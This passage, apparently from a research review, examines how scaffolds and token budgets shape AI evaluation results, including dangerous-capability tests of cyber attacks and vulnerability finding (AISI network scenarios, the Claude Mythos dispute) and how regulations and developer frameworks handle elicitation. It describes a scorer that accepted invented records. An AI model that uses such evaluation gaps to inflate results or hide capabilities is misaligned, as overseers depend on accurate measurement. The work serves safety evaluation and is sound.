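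Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. So a company choosing an agent to buy can trust a leaderboard of complete systems more than someone who wants to know which underlying model is best. To rank the models themselves, evaluators need to test them in more scaffolds, because Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10.

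Gundlach and colleagues also found large changes in rank between scaffolds. On GAIA, two models kept the same order in two scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in Claude Code and in the benchmark's own scaffold were negatively correlated. This may be consistent with the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found there, because the leaderboard shows Claude Code only with Anthropic's models, and a few similar models can easily change places even when a wider range of models keeps roughly the same order.

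### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

A stronger model might plan without being told to, recover from a badly designed tool, or write a better one itself. The gain from a good scaffold would then shrink as models improve.

SWE-bench Verified submissions offer some evidence that scores vary less across scaffolds as models improve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups public submissions by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of the tasks, a range of 29.8 points. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, had a range of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds. The trend is not uniform, since the older GPT-4o had a range of only 15.6 points across six scaffolds.

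Teams entered these submissions at different times and put different amounts of work into them, so the comparison was not controlled. One company submitted the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the number of solved tasks rose from 198 to 277 to 314 out of 500. Continued work on a single scaffold covered most of the range across all nine submissions. Starace cites a separate comparison in which the same model scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more, so the early gains were probably real.

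In more recent experiments, scaffolds also had small effects on the scores of very strong models. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then the command line, and then tried a year-old version. In each case, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved differed from its normal result by at most one. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.5 points for Inkling but by only 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3.

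However, the gap in points has to shrink as scores approach 100%. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, while Inkling failed 15.9% in its worst and 8.4% in its best. Switching from the worst scaffold to the best cut each model's failures by a little under half, so the proportional benefit was almost equal. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, a range of 8 points, though a difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

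Starace predicted before the experiment that frontier models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the difference in GAIA score between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding attempts that the provider's error spoiled.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (largest) | 3 points | 28 points |
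| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The prediction holds for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones, where Opus has the largest gap of all. If the spoiled attempts count as wrong, Sonnet has the smallest gap of the three at both levels, which doesn't fit the prediction either. Reasoning before the answer was also switched off for every model, which may have made explicit planning by the scaffold more useful than usual.

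Liu and Han's results also show no steady trend with ability. Qwen3.8-27B was stronger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the easier tasks but had the larger gap between scaffolds, apparently because of the reply limit. The experiments together suggest that a strong model needs little help on tasks it already solves almost every time. It remains unclear whether it also needs less help on tasks at the edge of its ability, which is what evaluators most want to know.

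### Working scaffolds and no scaffold

Nearly all these experiments compare scaffolds that already work. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model read files, run commands, see the results and try again. mini-SWE-agent does this with a single tool, which gives the model access to almost everything a computer can do. A 2-point difference between these scaffolds doesn't show how the model would do without these abilities.

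Studies that change more of what the scaffold provides tend to find larger effects. *GVS5H* (2026) tested models on programming problems with a single call and with a scaffold in which the model manages its own work over many calls. Every model did better with the scaffold, at about three times the cost on average. The cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna with the scaffold matched a single call to GPT-5.6-Terra for less than half the price.

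*KernelGenBench* (2026) tests models on writing kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. Accuracy was 60% in a fixed loop that returned error messages and prompted the model for a corrected version, and 87% in Claude Code, which let the model investigate and debug freely. Several parts of the scaffold changed at once, so the 27-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them. On one group of kernels, the fixed loop solved 24%, compared with 28% for independent attempts, apparently because the model kept patching the same faulty program.

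Karten and colleagues reported a rise of more than 65 points on ARC-AGI-3. This can't be compared directly with the difference of a few points between two coding scaffolds, because a system that has collected knowledge about the games in earlier attempts is doing a different task from a model that sees them for the first time.

At the other extreme, a scaffold can do so much of the task that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without any language model scored 96.8. The scoring program also checked only the format of the records, so invented records could score as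 well as real ones.

The researchers then gave these decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored zero. Llama had fetched most of the records when the scaffold handled the rest of the work, but it could not put together a valid submission by itself. With the original scaffold, all seven models in a follow-up test had submitted exactly the same data.

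## Attributing a dangerous capability to the model or the scaffold

When a model in a scaffold passes a test for a dangerous capability, the developer has to decide what to restrict. It could withhold the model, remove a tool from the product, or limit each user's tokens. Whether each restriction would reduce the danger depends on who else could assemble the same system, and a reader usually can't tell that from the statement "the model can do this."

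### What "the model can do this" may mean

Suppose an evaluator says a system can do a task if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts. The claim that a model can do the task could still mean at least four different things.

| Reading | What the evaluator has to try | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| With a plain loop | a command line and enough turns to use it | a better scaffold might succeed |
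| With the best scaffold known | published scaffolds and the evaluator's own | someone may write a better one |
| With any scaffold a given attacker could build | whatever that attacker's skill, money and time allow | a stronger attacker might succeed |
| Within a stated budget | one setup, up to a fixed number of tokens, attempts or dollars | a larger budget might be enough |

These readings can overlap because every scaffold also runs on some budget. But the claim must include some limit on the scaffold, since an unrestricted scaffold could contain the finished solution and make even a lookup table seem capable.

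If a model succeeds with a plain loop, the result matters for almost every attacker, because such a loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. A success with the best known scaffold may matter less if that scaffold is private and took experts a year to build.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a measured score is only a lower bound on what an attacker who can copy the evaluator's setup could achieve. METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds in this sense. According to Starace, METR tuned scaffolds for two to three engineer-weeks for two of the models it tested and did less tuning for the others, so the bound may be tighter for those two.

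Reporting the best score from many scaffolds can overstate performance. If ten scaffolds are equally good and scores vary by a few points from run to run, the best of the ten scores will probably be a few points too high. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and another to score it.

### Whether the weights or the whole system matters

One view is that a dangerous capability should be attributed to the weights, because anyone can add a scaffold later. The argument is strongest for models with published weights, which a developer can't take back. It also fits the finding that a plain command-line loop often scores about as well as a more elaborate coding scaffold. But not every scaffold is easy to build, and a new one can make an old model more dangerous even though its weights haven't changed since the evaluation.

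Alex Zhang, first author of *Recursive Language Models*, thinks that the scaffold should count as part of the language model. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), he points out that a language model was originally any probabilistic function from text to text. A neural network inside a scaffold also maps text to text, so the two together fit the definition. Zhang expects that the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds.

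This boundary makes sense for users, who only deal with the complete system. It is less useful for deciding what to protect. A thief who steals the weights may not get the scaffold, and someone who copies the scaffold can put a different network inside it.

A third view is that nobody can cleanly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, writes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that it cannot precisely quantify how much each contributed to its results. Training can make the separation even harder. Cursor, for example, trains its Composer model inside the scaffold that customers use, so the weights have adapted to that scaffold. A strong model can also write tools that its scaffold lacks.

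Because of these difficulties, an evaluator can't cleanly divide credit for a capability between the model and the scaffold, but can still measure the effect of changing one while keeping the other fixed.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests a weak and a strong model in a plain and a rich scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same budget. These invented numbers are the shares of tasks solved:

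| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model | 40% | 70% |

Upgrading both parts raises the score by 60 points. If we upgrade the scaffold first, it adds 20 points and the model then adds 40, so the scaffold gets a third of the credit. If we upgrade the model first, each part adds 30 points, so the scaffold gets half. Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold 42%. The variance calculation from the previous section, applied to these four averages, gives the scaffold 33%, the model 65% and their interaction about 1%. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

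The order matters because the two upgrades interact. The rich scaffold adds 20 points for the weak model and 30 for the strong one. If it added 20 points for both, the strong model would reach 60% in the rich scaffold instead of 70%.

The choice of scale even changes which model the scaffold helps more. The strong model gains more points, but the weak model's odds (successes divided by failures) grow by a slightly larger factor, 3.9 compared with 3.5.

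The four scores are more useful for a safety decision than any share attributed to the model or the scaffold. If a system becomes dangerous when it solves 50% of the tasks, only the strong model in the rich scaffold is dangerous, and withholding either the strong model or the rich scaffold is enough to prevent that. If the threshold is 35%, the strong model is dangerous in both scaffolds and the weak model in neither, so the strong model is the part to restrict. If the threshold is 25%, the weak model is also dangerous in the rich scaffold, so withholding the strong model is not enough.

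### Three tests

Real evaluations rarely fill in all four cells, but three tests can provide much of the same information.

The evaluator can swap the model while keeping the scaffold, tasks and budget the same. The replacements should include a model that attackers can already get and, where possible, a simple script with no model. If the score hardly falls, withholding the stronger model will do little to keep the capability from attackers. On ComtradeBench, an extreme case, a script scored almost as well as the models.

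The evaluator can also keep the model and swap in simpler scaffolds, down to a plain loop. If the score hardly falls, removing features from the product will do little to keep the capability from users, because they can easily write such a loop themselves.

Finally, the evaluator can list the task knowledge in the scaffold, such as solution methods, worked examples, hints about where to look, and checkers that recognize success. The score doesn't show any of this. MAKER made a million correct moves, for example, but its prompt contained the whole solution method. The evaluator can then remove the items one at a time and ask who could supply each one.

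Suppose the rich scaffold in the example includes a procedure written by an expert, and removing that procedure lowers the strong model's score from 70% to 45%. Most of the scaffold's 30-point gain then came from the expert's procedure. An attacker with a similar scaffold but no such expertise would score closer to 45% than to 70%.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

AISI's cyber evaluations show how much a result can depend on the budget. AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, each gave models from November 2025 or earlier much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

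In these tests, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

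A budget of 50 million tokens is inexpensive. Runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, if a run costs $10 and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $50 on average. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost no runs succeed, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because runs that have already gone wrong continue for longer.

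The budget effect depends partly on the scaffold. To let models use 50 million tokens, AISI had to compact the history to fit the context window. However, AISI compared the models in the same type of scaffold, so the newer models' larger gains suggest that using a long run well also depends on the model.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the operator. Each generation of models also did better than the one before at the same budget, so both the weights and the budget affected performance.

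Other fields show similar gains. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a later AISI study in which success on software tasks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. Success on mathematics and academic questions rose by about 22% up to five million tokens.

A token cap can still be useful for comparing models. AISI limits runs to 2.5 million tokens when it measures cyber time horizons, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The resulting trend shows how models improve at a fixed token budget, not what an attacker who paid for more tokens could do.

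Evaluators can also report how many failed attempts reached the token limit. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Another model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, did so in 19%. Most of the first model's failures therefore show only that it did not finish within its limit. A higher limit would probably turn only some of them into successes, since the gains from extra tokens slowed considerably after about 150,000.

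### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organizations access to it. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The announcement described several of the flaws, including old ones in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

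Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company that runs its own system for finding and fixing such flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. He gave small, inexpensive models the part of the code that contained each flaw, along with some context. All eight models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights per token. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, but one model that uses 5.1 billion weights per token explained it almost completely in a single call.

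A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had already done the searching, so the models only had to distinguish a needle from a single straw, not find one in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, and that the results are an upper bound on what these models would do in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way.

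Semgrep, which makes software for scanning code, tested how much the narrowing matters. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the single function that contained the flaw. The table shows how often four of the models made the FreeBSD flaw their main finding. (Semgrep gives conflicting counts for the fifth, DeepSeek R1.)

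| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The weights were the same in both columns, so nearly all the difference came from how the code was selected. But selecting a function doesn't always require knowing where the flaw is, because a scaffold could give the model every function in turn. Whether this works depends on how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there.

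Fort tested this after a reader pointed out the problem. He gave six models the faulty FreeBSD function and the version its developers had fixed, running each model three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed one. If the same rates held for ordinary code and one function in a thousand had such a flaw, only about one report in 670 would be right. The fixed function may be unusually misleading because it closely resembles the faulty one. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three correct answers on the fixed version are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 60%.

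Fort takes the false alarms as further evidence that the rest of the system matters, because something has to filter them out. That is reasonable, but the need for a filter also weakens the claim that the small models matched Mythos. His experiment doesn't show whether the filter could be an ordinary program that runs the code and checks for a crash, or whether it would need a stronger model.

Mythos also produces false alarms. AISLE later described a Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl developers found that one was real but minor, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. This was a single scan of a program that experts had already examined carefully, so it is weak evidence of Mythos's success rate on other programs.

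Neither Fort nor Semgrep ran Mythos and the smaller models in the same complete scaffold. According to Fort, Anthropic's scaffold ranks files by how exposed they are, lets the model run code to test its hypotheses, and validates the results. Semgrep used one simple prompt, and Fort used single calls with no tools. A proper comparison would give each model the full codebase and the same tools and budget, then record the real flaws found, false alarms and costs.

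AISI's tests come closer for complete attacks. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish the other network, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the difference between the two models there could be due to chance.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Fort's, that many models can recognize some serious flaws once someone has located the relevant code. The experiments do not show that small models can search a large codebase reliably or carry out a long attack. Fort acknowledges that building a working attack may depend more on frontier models. All three companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model, AISLE operates a system that finds such flaws, and Semgrep sells tools that narrow the search.

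### Safety scores and the format of the question

Scaffolds might also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 of the 62,808 answers remained.

| Scaffold | Average change in the share of safe answers |
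|---|---|
| ReAct, with a few simple tools | −0.8 points |
| A second call criticizes the first answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce: separate calls answer parts of the question, and another combines them | −7.3 points |

Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it divided a question. In a sample of 150 questions, the dividing step received the options in 75 cases, but no later call received them in more than five. The model therefore answered an open question, and a final call turned the result back into a choice.

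The format alone can change the score a lot. In a separate experiment, asking the same questions in open form instead of multiple choice raised the score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. Some of this increase is due to scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones. When the format stayed the same, adding a scaffold made almost no difference. In open form, direct calls gave 843 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, and the scaffold gave 837. In multiple choice, both gave 772. But every call in that scaffold received the whole question, so we can't tell from this experiment exactly how much of the 7.3-point drop came from the missing options.

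The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the main experiment, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. As with the coding benchmarks, the scaffold can have a large effect on particular models even when its share of the variance is small. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which averages to a rise of only one point. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in the configuration people will use.

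These results are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. The questions were short, and the ReAct agent had no web search and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. A scaffold that hardly changes an answer about a stereotype could still make a large difference in a task with hundreds of steps.

### The EU code of practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, such as enabling large cyberattacks. The Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement scheduled to begin a year later.

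The chapter applies to models, not complete AI systems, but it doesn't treat a model as weights alone. Versions with access to different tools count as versions of the same model. A risk assessment should also consider the software people may integrate the model into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

Developers have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and token budget or by training the model further. This has to meet at least two standards:

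- It must match what relevant attackers could get out of the model.
- It must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

These requirements are close to the attacker reading of capability plus a test of the deployed system. They don't specify how skilled or well funded the attacker is, which depends on the scenario. For weight theft, however, the code defines one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros.

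A better scaffold requires a new assessment if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The developer then has to update its report to the EU's AI Office. The code's examples of changes that can have this effect include new tools, more computing power at run time, new integrations into AI systems, and better evaluation methods. If the developer makes the change to the model, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the change. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the developer has a reasonable time after learning of it to finish the assessment.

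In the two-by-two example, suppose a developer tested the strong model only in the plain scaffold and accepted its score of 40% because the limit was 50%. Someone then publishes the rich scaffold, which raises the score to 70%. That would undermine the developer's case. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, and a margin of more than 10 points would have ruled out a score of 40%.

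Developers must also say in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case. Naming a score in a public scaffold or a token budget would make those conditions easier to check. For their most capable models, developers generally have to provide an updated report every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

### Company frameworks

The large developers also have their own policies for dangerous capabilities. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, apply to "AI systems", so a better scaffold could push an unchanged model over one of them. One of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns users with a basic technical education, and another concerns a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist.

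Anthropic's policy has two conditions for automating AI research, and meeting either one reaches the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A system that could do the work at a hundred times the cost would not meet this condition. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which doesn't depend on a cost comparison.

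Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company considers this impossible at the current pace of development. The May 2025 version was more specific. It used a capability assessment to determine which safeguards a model needed. Evaluators were to allow for the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting available to realistic attackers. The policy also called for a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, even if the weights hadn't changed.

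OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for testing models with the best scaffolds available at the time, and for training them further if OpenAI plans to release the weights. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. New agent systems can require their own evaluation, as can major new features that make an earlier report inapplicable. OpenAI also commits to tracking progress in elicitation and reassessing its tests as needed, but the framework doesn't specify how much better a scaffold has to be to prompt a reassessment.

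The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to test models with scaffolds similar to those that people will probably build around them. It relies on regular testing, with alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If the thresholds are far enough below that level, they leave some room for scaffolds to improve between tests.

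Developers vary in what they report. For example, according to a comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results over five tries in some tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

### Laws based on training compute

Some laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A new scaffold or a larger token budget adds nothing to either law's total, because the extra computation happens when the model runs.

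The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding. The Commission can designate such models individually, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the tools a model can use. A training-compute threshold can therefore serve as a first filter, but it can't show that a model below it is safe in every scaffold.

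The filter may already miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and sees it as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more.

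Another measure is the pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains from that stage. It also misses any gain from a scaffold, since researchers measure it on the network alone. The strong model would have the same loss in the plain scaffold, where it scores 40%, as in the rich one, where it scores 70%.
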